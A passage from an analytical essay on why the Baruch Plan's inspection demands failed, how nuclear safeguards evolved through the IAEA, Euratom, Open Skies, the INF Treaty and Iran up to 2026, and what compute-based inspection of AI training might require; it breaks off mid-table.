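Gromyko's later opinion is better evidence. The historian David Holloway quotes it in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb, and added that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. The remark comes from a book that Gromyko's son published in 2009, and Gromyko, as an ambassador in New York, may not have known what Stalin was thinking in 1946. If Stalin refused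 partly because he expected Truman to refuse, the remark also doesn't show what he would have done had he believed an American promise, though it is hard to see what could have made him believe one.

Zaidi and Dafoe find other signs that Stalin meant to have the bomb in any case. He did not seem to fear its effects or an arms race, and he thought he could catch up with the Americans or offset their lead with larger conventional forces. One historian they cite estimates that the Soviet programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one. Since Stalin was spending that much while Soviet cities were still in ruins, he would probably have wanted a great deal in return for stopping.

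The access explanation is hard to test because Stalin would have kept surveyors out whether he was protecting targets, ashamed of how weak the country was, or hiding the plants where he was building a bomb. Separating these motives requires looking at what Soviet leaders said to each other about inspection.

### Skobeltsyn's letter and the cables of November 1946

In public, the Soviet position on inspection changed considerably during 1946. In July Gromyko told a private committee meeting that the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that no inspection could guarantee peace. A New Zealand newspaper reported his remarks under the headline *Atomic Energy*. That autumn Alexandrov, who later declined to discuss the survey rules, signed the scientists' finding that control was technologically feasible. The Spectator's *Towards Atomic Control* (1946) called his signature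 the first sign that Russian policy might be changing.

Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, pushed for a change in the Soviet position. On 12 October he wrote to Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, and to Beria, who supervised the bomb project. According to Holloway's account for the Wilson Center, he urged them to abandon their "passive defense" in the commission. He thought the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification and control. Just over two weeks later, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Holloway presumes that the letter and Stalin's statement were connected.

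In *Cable No. 198*, sent from New York on 7 November, Molotov (1946) told Stalin that the American press was "bombarding" the Soviet disarmament proposals because they did not mention international control. He suggested adding a clause on permanent control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and pointed out that older Soviet disarmament drafts had included permanent control commissions with inspectors. If the United Nations adopted the clause, Moscow would have to follow it with more specific proposals. The detailed Soviet scheme came seven months later, in June 1947.

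Stalin, who was staying at Sochi and signed his cables "Druzhkov", answered within two days. In *Incoming Cable No. 2030*, Stalin (1946) agreed to the clause but wanted to separate two kinds of control. Inspection of a ban on atomic weapons "can and should be constant", but inspection of cuts in ordinary forces should end once states had made the cuts, because after that it was "not to our advantage". He also suggested attaching the American text on inspection to the Soviet proposal, so that the whole could pass as a joint Russian-American one.

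Molotov then drafted a clause with two commissions, a temporary one for arms cuts and a permanent one for atomic weapons. In *Cable Nos. 423-424* of 25 November, Molotov (1946) advised leaving out the words that showed the first commission was temporary, because they would make the Soviet position easier to criticise. Stalin agreed.

Neither man mentioned mines, ore or surveys in these cables. Stalin accepted permanent atomic inspectors in principle, apparently without alarm and without asking where they would go. He may have had no great objection to inspectors at sites he chose himself, which would fit the proposals of June 1947. Or he may have assumed that no inspector would ever arrive. Holloway leans towards the second interpretation. He argues that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so it made sense to criticise the Baruch plan and offer a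 coherent alternative, whether or not he thought agreement possible or desirable. Molotov's complaint about the American press supports Holloway's argument.

Stalin's remark about ordinary forces is slight evidence for the opposite view. If he had thought of inspection only as rhetoric, he would not have needed to care how long it lasted. He seems to have seen lasting inspection of ordinary forces, where the Soviet Union was strong, as a real disadvantage. The United States had all the atomic bombs, so permanent inspection of an atomic ban would have constrained the Americans first. Stalin was also careful about information in general. In *Incoming Cable No. 2209*, from early December, Stalin (1946) advised Molotov against proposing a deadline for states to report on their armed forces, because other delegations would see through it.

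The cables weaken the broadest version of the claim, that a closed society could not even discuss admitting inspectors. Stalin could discuss it, and his diplomats later offered to let inspectors enter declared mines. At the Central Asian mines, those inspectors would have met prisoners and seen very poor ore. Either Moscow did not mean the offer, or the camps and the poor ore were not enough on their own to make it refuse inspections.

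### The veto and the order of stages

Moscow gave two other main reasons for rejecting the plan, the loss of the veto and the order of the stages. Both were at least partly related to access.

In the cable of 9 November Stalin approved an instruction, for internal use only, on the use of the veto, and told Molotov to stress in speeches that the Soviet Union had never misused the veto. The proposed inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union could hope to block unwelcome visits. To prevent this, a Mexican amendment printed by the United Nations (1946) with the draft First Report barred every government from using a veto to obstruct "the course of control or inspection". The argument over the veto at the end of 1946 was therefore partly about who could block inspections. By 1948, when Katz-Suchy accepted that the unanimity rule should apply only in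 the Security Council itself, the argument was mostly about punishment.

The Americans could have given way on punishment without giving up much. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value. According to the Department of Energy, American officials disagreed among themselves about the veto but never considered concessions on the Authority or on introducing control in stages. Dropping Baruch's demand on the veto would have left the surveys in place, and Soviet diplomats never suggested that they would accept surveys on those terms. The veto was a real grievance, but it does not by itself explain the Soviet refusal.

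The order of stages is a better rival explanation, because the survey came near the beginning and American disarmament had no date. We can test it against the treaties that Soviet diplomats proposed. Their draft of June 1946 gave the United States three months to destroy its bombs, and their 1948 proposal started the ban and the controls together. On either timetable, a map of Soviet factories would have lost much of its value to American planners, who would have had no lawful atomic bombs left. If the order of stages had been the main trouble, Soviet diplomats could have offered surveys in exchange for the order they wanted, but they did not do so in three years of talks.

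This suggests, but does not prove, that surveys were an obstacle whatever the timetable. Negotiators seldom put their last concession in a draft, and the majority never proposed such an exchange. A suspicious general staff might also have expected the Americans to hide some bombs, in which case the map would still have been dangerous.

### Would the United States have admitted foreign surveyors?

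Because the Soviets refused, Congress never had to vote on the question. In June 1946 Smith had suggested answering Gromyko with an offer to discuss controls on all weapons, provided that every country allowed unhampered inspection of its military establishments and factories. He suggested this only if Washington could make the offer "in all sincerity", and admitted that he could not judge how the American public would take it. Doyle reported that United Nations specialists thought the United States might not want to agree to such inspection. Smith's idea went beyond atomic energy, but the later majority plan allowed no exemption for military land, so the same doubt applied to it.

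In December 1945, Wu writes, the Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg and other members of Congress repeatedly sought assurances that the government would release no atomic information before adequate safeguards existed, and Truman gave those assurances. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada hardened opinion early the next year. Pollsters found that support for international control fell whenever their questions mentioned bomb secrets. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman chose Baruch as negotiator largely because Congress and conservatives in general would accept him.

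Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, while the UN commission was in session. The Act forbade exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. A treaty was still possible, because any of the Act's rules that conflicted with a later international agreement would lapse. But a treaty needed two thirds of the Senate, so 33 of the 96 senators could have blocked it. On 2 August the Senate accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but excluded disputes that the United States itself judged to be domestic. The majority plan, with its surveys and warrants, would have required the same senators to accept much more than that.

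The mining companies were a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Hancock's note of the April meeting includes the remark that there were happily "no vested interests outside of our own". This overlooked the Belgian company that mined the Congo's uranium, but it shows that Baruch's circle had American business in mind. By 1947 the majority plan no longer called for international ownership of mines, only of the ore taken from them. American law already made a similar distinction. The Atomic Energy Act left most existing deposits in private hands but required a government licence to transfer more than small amounts of mined ore. Under the majority plan, a Colorado company would have dealt with an international owner of its ore instead of a powerful national customer. It might have disliked the change without losing much freedom to sell.

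The government had more to hide than the companies. Zaidi and Dafoe mention that control might have exposed how few bombs the United States had and its effort to monopolise the world's rich uranium. Geologists looking for ore in Colorado would have discovered neither secret, and would have learned little about American industry that was not already in print, so Congress might well have admitted them. Congress would have found it far harder to accept inspectors at a bomb store, but the majority plan set no date for sending any. The American offer of equal access was therefore never seriously tested, and a fair timetable would have made ratification more difficult.

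### How historians divide

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They emphasize access, which they discuss as a transparency–security trade-off. Any scheme open enough to assure the United States that nobody was secretly building bombs would have exposed the Soviet Union to an unacceptable risk. They also describe Stalin's commitment to the bomb, weak support in Washington, and American policymaking that was confused from the start. Their list of changes that might have made agreement possible includes Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, equal military power, and fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia, but not a plan that asked for less access. That omission is reasonable if no weaker plan could have satisfied the Americans.

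Holloway puts more weight on what Stalin wanted. His explanation starts from the crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, and he treats the Soviet proposals largely as political manoeuvre. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko blame both governments in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, Stalin was sure that the Americans meant to use the bomb against him and would do anything to build his own. Truman, in the same summary, discovered that cooperation would be political suicide, especially once the public learned of Soviet atomic spies. According to the Times Higher Education review, Craig and Radchenko describe enormous obstacles but seem reluctant to call the outcome inevitable.

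Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, blames the confrontational atmosphere for undoing Acheson's effort and suggests that success might have prevented the Cold War. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

Much of this disagreement is about whether Stalin could have wanted any agreement, and the cables do not settle that. The cables matter less for judging the majority plan itself, because Soviet diplomats rejected general surveys in 1946, 1947 and 1948, including in drafts that gave them the timetable they wanted. The demand for surveys was therefore very likely enough to keep Stalin from signing, even if the Americans had conceded everything else. International ownership of ore mattered less. It had an economic cost, and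 India disliked it too, but a government can sell ore to an agency without letting anyone fly over its factories.

### A treaty without surveys

The surveys were also necessary for the failure only if the negotiations would have succeeded without them. One way to test this is to imagine that the other governments had accepted the Soviet proposals of June 1947 as they stood, with no surveys for undeclared sites.

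The Soviet project relied heavily in its early years on ore imported from Jáchymov and Saxony, and inspectors could have accounted for that ore better than the majority feared. Geologists everywhere knew the Jáchymov mines, and Germans leaving the Soviet zone could describe the Saxon ones, so Moscow could hardly have left either district undeclared. Inspectors who weighed the ore there would have known roughly how much went east, and could have asked to see it in the Soviet Union.

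The Central Asian mines were another matter. If Moscow had left them undeclared and run a secret reactor on their ore alone, a rough calculation shows how long it would have had to wait. The mines yielded ore for about 25 tonnes of metal in 1947. By 1950 they were handling more than 600,000 tonnes of ore a year, which at the 1947 yield of one tonne of metal from 7,000 tonnes of ore makes about 86 tonnes of metal. If output rose steadily between those years, the running total would have been:

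- 25 tonnes by the end of 1947
- 70 tonnes by the end of 1948
- 136 tonnes by the end of 1949
- 150 tonnes, enough to load an industrial reactor, early in 1950

The real reactor started in 1948. Inspection of the Czechoslovak and German mines might therefore have delayed the Soviet bomb by about two years. The delay would have been shorter if the mills had improved their yield, or if Moscow had kept back the uranium it took from Germany in 1945.

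Aerial surveys would have made the secret mines very hard to hide. The combine dug 176,000 tonnes of ore in 1947. At 1.6 tonnes per cubic metre, that leaves about 110,000 cubic metres of waste, 24 times the volume of the heap in the earlier closed-valley example.

| Soviet activity | Declared sites only | With aerial and ground surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping ore from Jáchymov and Saxony | Likely to detect | Likely to detect |
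| Undeclared mining in Central Asia | Only after a tip-off | Very likely to detect |
| An undeclared industrial reactor | Only after a tip-off | Likely to detect, from its size and need for water |
| Hiding uranium taken from Germany in 1945 | Unlikely to detect | Unlikely to detect |
| Assembling bombs in a workshop | Unlikely to detect | Unlikely to detect |

Governments could detect a test explosion without entering the country that carried it out, but by then that country already had the bomb. An American aircraft flying over the Pacific picked up fallout from the Soviet test of August 1949 within a week.

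Moscow would not even have needed a secret reactor, because its own proposals would have let it stockpile plutonium openly. Stalin could have signed a treaty on those terms and continued most of his programme, which is a good reason to think he might have signed it. For the same reason, the Americans would probably have refused it. The demand for surveys was enough to keep Stalin out of the majority plan. Dropping it would probably have led either to a treaty that the Americans refused or to one that both governments signed but that delayed the Soviet bomb by a couple of years at most.

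## What states accepted after 1949: narrower inspection without ownership of mines

In December 1950 the British delegate, Sir Gladwyn Jebb, responded in the General Assembly to a suggestion that governments could drop many provisions of the majority plan without real risk. "I wish this were so", he said (UN General Assembly, *323rd Plenary Meeting*, 1950). He said Britain would keep to the plan until someone persuaded it that there was a better one, but over the following decades governments dropped most of the plan.

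### How ownership of ore ended

In January 1952 the Assembly dissolved the UN Atomic Energy Commission and passed its work to a new Disarmament Commission, which was to start from the majority plan unless someone devised one at least as effective. By then both sides had stocks of nuclear fuel that no surveyor could find. In May 1955 the Soviet government admitted in its disarmament proposals that a state could hide bomb-making from any inspectors. That September the American negotiator, Harold Stassen, placed a reservation on every position the United States had taken before that summer's Geneva summit, including its support for the majority plan, which Washington never resumed. Ore was also becoming plentiful, and by 1957 the American government had so much on order that it stopped expanding its purchases.

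Eisenhower had already proposed a much weaker kind of international custody. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, he suggested that governments give some of their uranium and nuclear fuel to an agency, which would store it and supply it for peaceful work. Each government would choose how much to give and keep the rest, so no survey would be needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 with powers to do this, but states preferred to buy from each other. The agency owns no mines, but since 2019 it has owned a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to load one large power reactor, for members whose suppliers cut them off.

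International ownership survived in one treaty, by which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed in 1957 to found Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials* describes a fierce dispute among the six over Euratom's supply monopoly and its right to own nuclear fuel. West German industry wanted a free market, while the French argued that a monopoly would give every user equal access and make controls effective. The French also wanted Euratom to have as much influence in nuclear matters as the United States or the Soviet Union.

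The French position prevailed only formally. Under Article 86 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), plutonium and enriched uranium under Euratom safeguards belong to the Community. But Article 87 gives whoever lawfully holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards and a few other obligations, so a power company can use up fuel that the Community legally owns.

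Article 86 does not cover ore. Article 52, in the European Union (2016) text, creates a common supply policy for ores and fuel and bans practices meant to secure a privileged position for some users. A Supply Agency has the first option on ore mined in member states and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. Since 1960, however, buyers and sellers have been able to negotiate ore contracts themselves and send them to the Agency to conclude. France bypassed the Agency for a time, until the European Court of Justice ruled against it in 1971. In the 1990s a Portuguese mining company that could not sell its uranium asked the Agency to use its powers to help it, and lost in court. The Agency now uses its control over contracts mainly to discourage dependence on a single supplier.

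Euratom's inspection powers are closer to those of the majority plan. Its inspectors may at all times see the places, records and people that deal with safeguarded material. If anyone refuses them access, the European Commission can ask the president of the Court for an order, and the president must decide within three days. This resembles the international warrant that UN delegates discussed in 1947, except that the Court's rulings already bound Euratom's members. The members also exempted material they were processing for defence, so inspectors could not examine the French bomb programme.

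### Where safeguards begin

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. All its other members promise not to acquire any and accept IAEA inspections known as safeguards. The IAEA set out the standard terms for these inspections in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts with measurements, seals and cameras.

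Paragraph 33 excludes material in mining and ore processing. Under paragraph 34, full accounting begins when uranium is pure enough for enrichment or for making reactor fuel and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. Before then, the state only has to report certain exports and imports, and it does not have to tell the IAEA that it has a uranium mine.

Mines were excluded even though the UN delegates had thought in 1946 that they were the easiest places to inspect. Ore is many steps away from a bomb, and if a state has declared all its later plants, inspectors can catch the uranium there with far less work. Cost also mattered, as did commercial resentment from West Germany and Japan, which feared that inspectors would disrupt their nuclear industries and leak trade secrets while American and Soviet plants escaped inspection. The drafters therefore limited routine inspections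 to agreed "strategic points" in declared plants.

This reasoning fails if a state sends ore from an unreported mine to a secret plant. The IAEA treats 10 tonnes of natural uranium as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The mine in the earlier example produces ten times that amount, 100 tonnes, each year without any international accounting.

INFCIRC/153 is much closer to Gromyko's proposals of June 1947 than to the majority plan. States own and run everything, inspectors visit declared plants, and the IAEA can request a special inspection if it has reason to think the state's information is inadequate. The Security Council decides on punishment, subject to the veto. The agreement is weaker than Gromyko's offer on mines because it doesn't let inspectors into them, as he would have.

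### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Such a system failed in Iraq, which had joined the NPT. Inspectors checked the fuel of its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They had no routine right to enter other buildings on the site, where Iraqi scientists were developing magnetic separators of the kind the Manhattan Project had used in Tennessee. Iraq then built a larger separation plant at Tarmiya. American satellites could photograph Tarmiya, but analysts did not recognise its purpose before the 1991 Gulf War.

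Much of Iraq's uranium came from phosphate. A fertiliser complex at Al Qaim extracted about 100 tonnes as a by-product during the 1980s, and INFCIRC/153 did not require Iraq to report this production. Extraction from phosphate was also the route that had most weakened the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants' argument about mines.

UN and IAEA inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, under powers that the Security Council imposed on Iraq after its defeat. In June, Iraqi guards fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing a convoy of separator parts. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. How close it came depends on the part of the programme. The separators had made little more than a kilogram of low-enriched uranium, so they were probably years from producing enough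 for a bomb. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to take highly enriched fuel from its inspected reactors between visits and make one bomb within months, but the war stopped it.

In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states may add to INFCIRC/153. A state with a protocol in force must report the location, operating status and estimated capacity of every uranium mine and mill, along with its total national output. It must also report large stocks of uranium that is not yet pure enough for full safeguards. The IAEA can ask for the output of a single mine and visit on 24 hours' notice. Because the protocol does not require detailed accounts, an inspector can confirm that a mine exists and looks about the right size but cannot tell whether 5 per cent of its uranium is missing.

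The IAEA can ask to take environmental samples at places the state has not declared. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at a nearby place or by other means. The protocol also allows sampling across a wide area, which would be the closest equivalent to the ground surveys proposed in 1947, but the IAEA's board must separately approve this and has never done so.

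The protocol partly addresses the old Soviet complaint that inspectors would see too much. Under a procedure called managed access, a state can ask for arrangements to protect commercial secrets, maintain safety or withhold information that would help others make weapons. Its staff might cover equipment, turn off computer screens or choose the inspectors' route, as long as the inspectors can still establish that no undeclared nuclear work is going on. This keeps inspectors from seeing some sensitive information, while the delegates of 1947 had relied mostly on inspectors to keep quiet about what they saw. The United States insisted on more protection, and its own protocol lets it exclude places and activities of direct national security significance, an exemption that the majority plan had denied to every state.

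More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force. Baker finds no known major failure of IAEA inspection where one applies, but several under INFCIRC/153 alone. This record is encouraging, but it would not include a secret programme that remains undetected, and the states most likely to cheat can refuse to sign a protocol. According to Baker, inspectors looking for undeclared sites rely on their own limited information and on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to give them.

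### Open Skies and the satellites

Eisenhower revived the aerial survey at the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, in a proposal later known as Open Skies. The United States and the Soviet Union would exchange complete plans of their military establishments, and each would let the other photograph its territory from the air. Each government would keep the pictures it took, so the Soviet Union would not have to trust an agency with a Western majority. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told Eisenhower the same day that the proposal was an espionage scheme.

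Khrushchev had the same reason as Stalin to fear a map of Soviet targets, and the offer did not require either side to give up any weapons. But in November 1956 Moscow said it would consider aerial photography of a zone extending 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the two blocs in Europe. The only Soviet territory in the zone was the country's western edge, far from the uranium mines and the new industrial areas in the east. The two sides never agreed on a zone.

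By then the United States was taking the photographs without permission. Its U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956 and continued until the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August the Americans recovered the first film from a Corona spy satellite, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The Soviet Union launched its own photographic satellites in 1962 and soon stopped objecting to the American ones. In the arms treaties of 1972, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

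Satellites gave the Americans most of the information that aircraft would have gathered under the majority plan, and Moscow got no disarmament in return. The satellites also removed much of the secrecy that Blackett had thought the Soviet Union was right to protect. But gas centrifuges were making separation plants harder to recognise by the signs the 1946 delegates had expected to use.

A rough calculation shows how much less electricity centrifuges need. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. It takes about 5,400 of them to turn natural uranium into bomb material containing 25 kg of uranium-235. A diffusion plant uses roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit and a modern centrifuge plant about 50. If the plant makes one bomb's worth a year, its average demand for power is:

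- diffusion: 5,400 × 2,400 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 1,480 kilowatts
- centrifuges: 5,400 × 50 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 31 kilowatts

A building that draws 31 kilowatts uses as much power as a few dozen homes, so an analyst has little chance of spotting it in a satellite photograph unless someone has said where to look.

A form of Open Skies eventually came into force under a treaty signed in 1992, which let members from North America to Russia fly unarmed aircraft over each other's entire territory. The treaty set quotas for flights and limited how sharp the pictures could be, and every member could obtain copies of them. Flights began in 2002. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

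### Why Moscow accepted inspectors in 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, and each watched the other do it. Inspectors could visit listed bases at short notice, up to twenty times a year at first. American inspectors also lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

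The bargain was reciprocal in a way the majority plan was not. Both sides had the missiles and gave them up, and inspections began when the destruction did. The inspections were also narrow. Inspectors at Votkinsk could examine a vehicle or container only if it was large enough to hold a banned missile, and they had no right to search the countryside for hidden ones. Each side relied on satellites and spies to look for those.

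The Americans had originally wanted more, and early in 1987 they asked for inspections at suspected sites outside the list. The Soviet side was unexpectedly willing to agree. Washington then dropped the idea in August because American intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors at their own buildings. This reversal supports the suspicion that the American offer of equal access in the 1940s was safe to make partly because Moscow was sure to refuse, though a weapons treaty forty years later is not proof of how the Senate would have voted in 1947.

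Military parity and satellites had made inspection less dangerous for the Soviet Union, since an inspector at a listed base added little to what American analysts could see from space. Baker notes that the two countries agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But both had had satellites since the early 1960s and rough parity since about 1970, so these changes don't explain why they reached agreement only in 1987. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in March 1985 explains the timing better. The following year, his government accepted inspections of military exercises, from the ground or the air, with no right of refusal.

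Soviet leaders had made limited concessions on inspection before Gorbachev. In 1976 Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that let Americans observe large Soviet nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation, although it did not take effect until 1990. In 1982 the Soviet government offered to open some civil reactors to the IAEA. Soviet leaders seem to have found it easier to admit inspectors to a few places they had chosen than to accept a general right of search, as Stalin's cables of 1946 also suggest.

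INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it had detected through intelligence, and the treaty ended in 2019.

### Iran, 2021 to November 2026

Iran is an example of a state that accepted inspectors and later restricted their access. In February 2021 it stopped applying its Additional Protocol, and the IAEA lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States bombed three of them on 22 June, and the inspectors left for their safety.

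The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what followed. In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, according to an IAEA statement (2025). On 20 November the board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more.

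Since then, inspectors have reached only the Bushehr power station. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of broad principles for ending the war. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead, but fighting resumed within weeks. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, complained on 10 September that Iran had allowed no access to any nuclear facility during the latest reporting period. The board had put off referring the breach to the United Nations for more than a year, but then did so, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

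The most serious gap concerns 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for around ten bombs after further enrichment. As solid uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in centrifuges, it would fill about 130 litres, less than a bathtub, though it has to be stored in separate cylinders. The IAEA has seen regular traffic in commercial satellite photographs of the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of the material, but cannot tell from the photographs whether the uranium is still there. It also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the 2025 attacks began.

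In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), told the board in September that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", and that the law of treaties allows a state to suspend an obligation in such circumstances. He also pointed out that the IAEA had withdrawn its own inspectors. His argument is reasonable for a bombed site during a war, but weaker for the thirteen declared facilities that the 2025 attacks did not hit, only three of which are at Bushehr. His claim that Iran had never suspended its obligations is also hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025.

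Iran's other complaint resembles Blackett's. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran refused in November to discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It also asked the IAEA to prevent misuse of information about its programme, after Washington had offered up to $20 million for such information. There is no public evidence that the attackers used inspectors' data, and they had their own satellites and spies. Still, two governments bombed sites that Iran had opened to inspection, and other states with powerful enemies have probably noticed.

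On 13 November Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that some Iranian politicians were discussing leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Six days later the four Western powers pressed Iran to let inspectors back (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On 23 November Press TV's *Tehran rejects IAEA’s ‘entirely unreasonable’ inspection of bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported that a senior Iranian lawmaker had called the request to inspect the bombed sites "entirely unreasonable".

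International ownership would not obviously have helped. If an agency had owned the enriched uranium, Iran's refusal to account for it would have amounted to seizing the agency's property, but the agency still would not have known where the uranium was.

### What inspectors can no longer detect

| Demand in the majority plan | What became of it | Detection ability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agency owns ore once mined | Dropped; Euratom owns some nuclear fuel but not ore | Holding back ore is no longer a breach in itself |
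| Guards and accounts at mines | Dropped, then partly replaced by reports and occasional visits | Slow diversion of ore |
| Aerial surveys | Replaced by satellites, which need no consent | Little for large sites |
| Ground surveys | Replaced by sampling at chosen places, where a protocol applies | Small or underground sites |
| Entry by warrant, including military land | Dropped outside Euratom, which exempts defence material | Proof of what a suspected building contains |

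The secret mine in the closed valley would now be easier to find. Its waste heap, 30 metres on each side, would fill about 3,600 pixels of a commercial satellite photograph with half-metre pixels, which the IAEA could buy without asking anyone. It would be harder to do anything about the mine, though. If the state had an Additional Protocol in force, failing to declare the mine would be a breach, and inspectors could ask to take samples there.

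If the state had only the standard agreement, the mine would not break any rules as long as the state did not export or purify the uranium. The IAEA could request a special inspection if it suspected a hidden plant later in the production process, but it could not take the state to court for refusing. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, and the IAEA could only report the refusal to the Security Council; North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

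## What AI agreements would need to inspect: chips, data centres and laboratories, 2023 to 2026

No treaty gives inspectors a right to enter another country's AI data centres or laboratories, but since 2023 researchers have worked out in some detail what such inspectors would check. Most of their proposals would control compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the calculations they perform. Models also need data, software and skilled staff, but these are harder to control because people can copy data and software, and engineers can change employers.

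### Why the proposals start with chips

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training the most capable models, usually called frontier models, takes so many calculations that only advanced chips can finish them in a reasonable time. Very few companies can make those chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. China has its own chip designers and factories, so these companies do not control the whole supply.

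*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China about 15 per cent. An agreement between these two governments could therefore cover roughly nine-tenths of the known total, though the estimates leave out any secret clusters.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a "pause button" that would stop training runs above a set number of operations. They prefer this measure to tests for dangerous abilities, because testers can miss a danger nobody has thought of. Regulators can also count operations before a model is finished.

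Governments had already used the same measure. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's 2025 frontier AI law also uses the 10^26 threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

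### How big a site inspectors would have to find

Suppose a developer wants to do 10^26 operations in 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. Each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the maximum for Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022.

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips

Each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, so the whole site draws about 45 megawatts, as much as some 37,000 American homes. Under Biden's order, the developer would have had to report the training run but not the site, because the site's maximum speed is only about a third of the order's threshold for a cluster, 10^20 operations per second.

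Newer chips need less space and power for the same work. A chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which data centre companies began installing in large numbers in 2025, does about 10^15 useful operations a second if it also runs at 40 per cent of its maximum. The same run takes about 13,000 of these chips and, allowing 2 kilowatts for each, about 26 megawatts.

Frontier training runs have grown well past 10^26 operations, although the leading companies rarely publish the figures. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 1.5-billion-fold increase in training compute over fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year. If growth continued at that rate, a leading run in late 2026 would take about 4 × 10^27 operations. This is a guess, but a run of that size would need roughly half a million Blackwell chips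 and a gigawatt of power, the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers get the same performance from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls to an eighth in two years and a sixty-fourth in four.

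| For the same capability, in 90 days | A 10^26 run | A 4 × 10^27 run |
|---|---|---|
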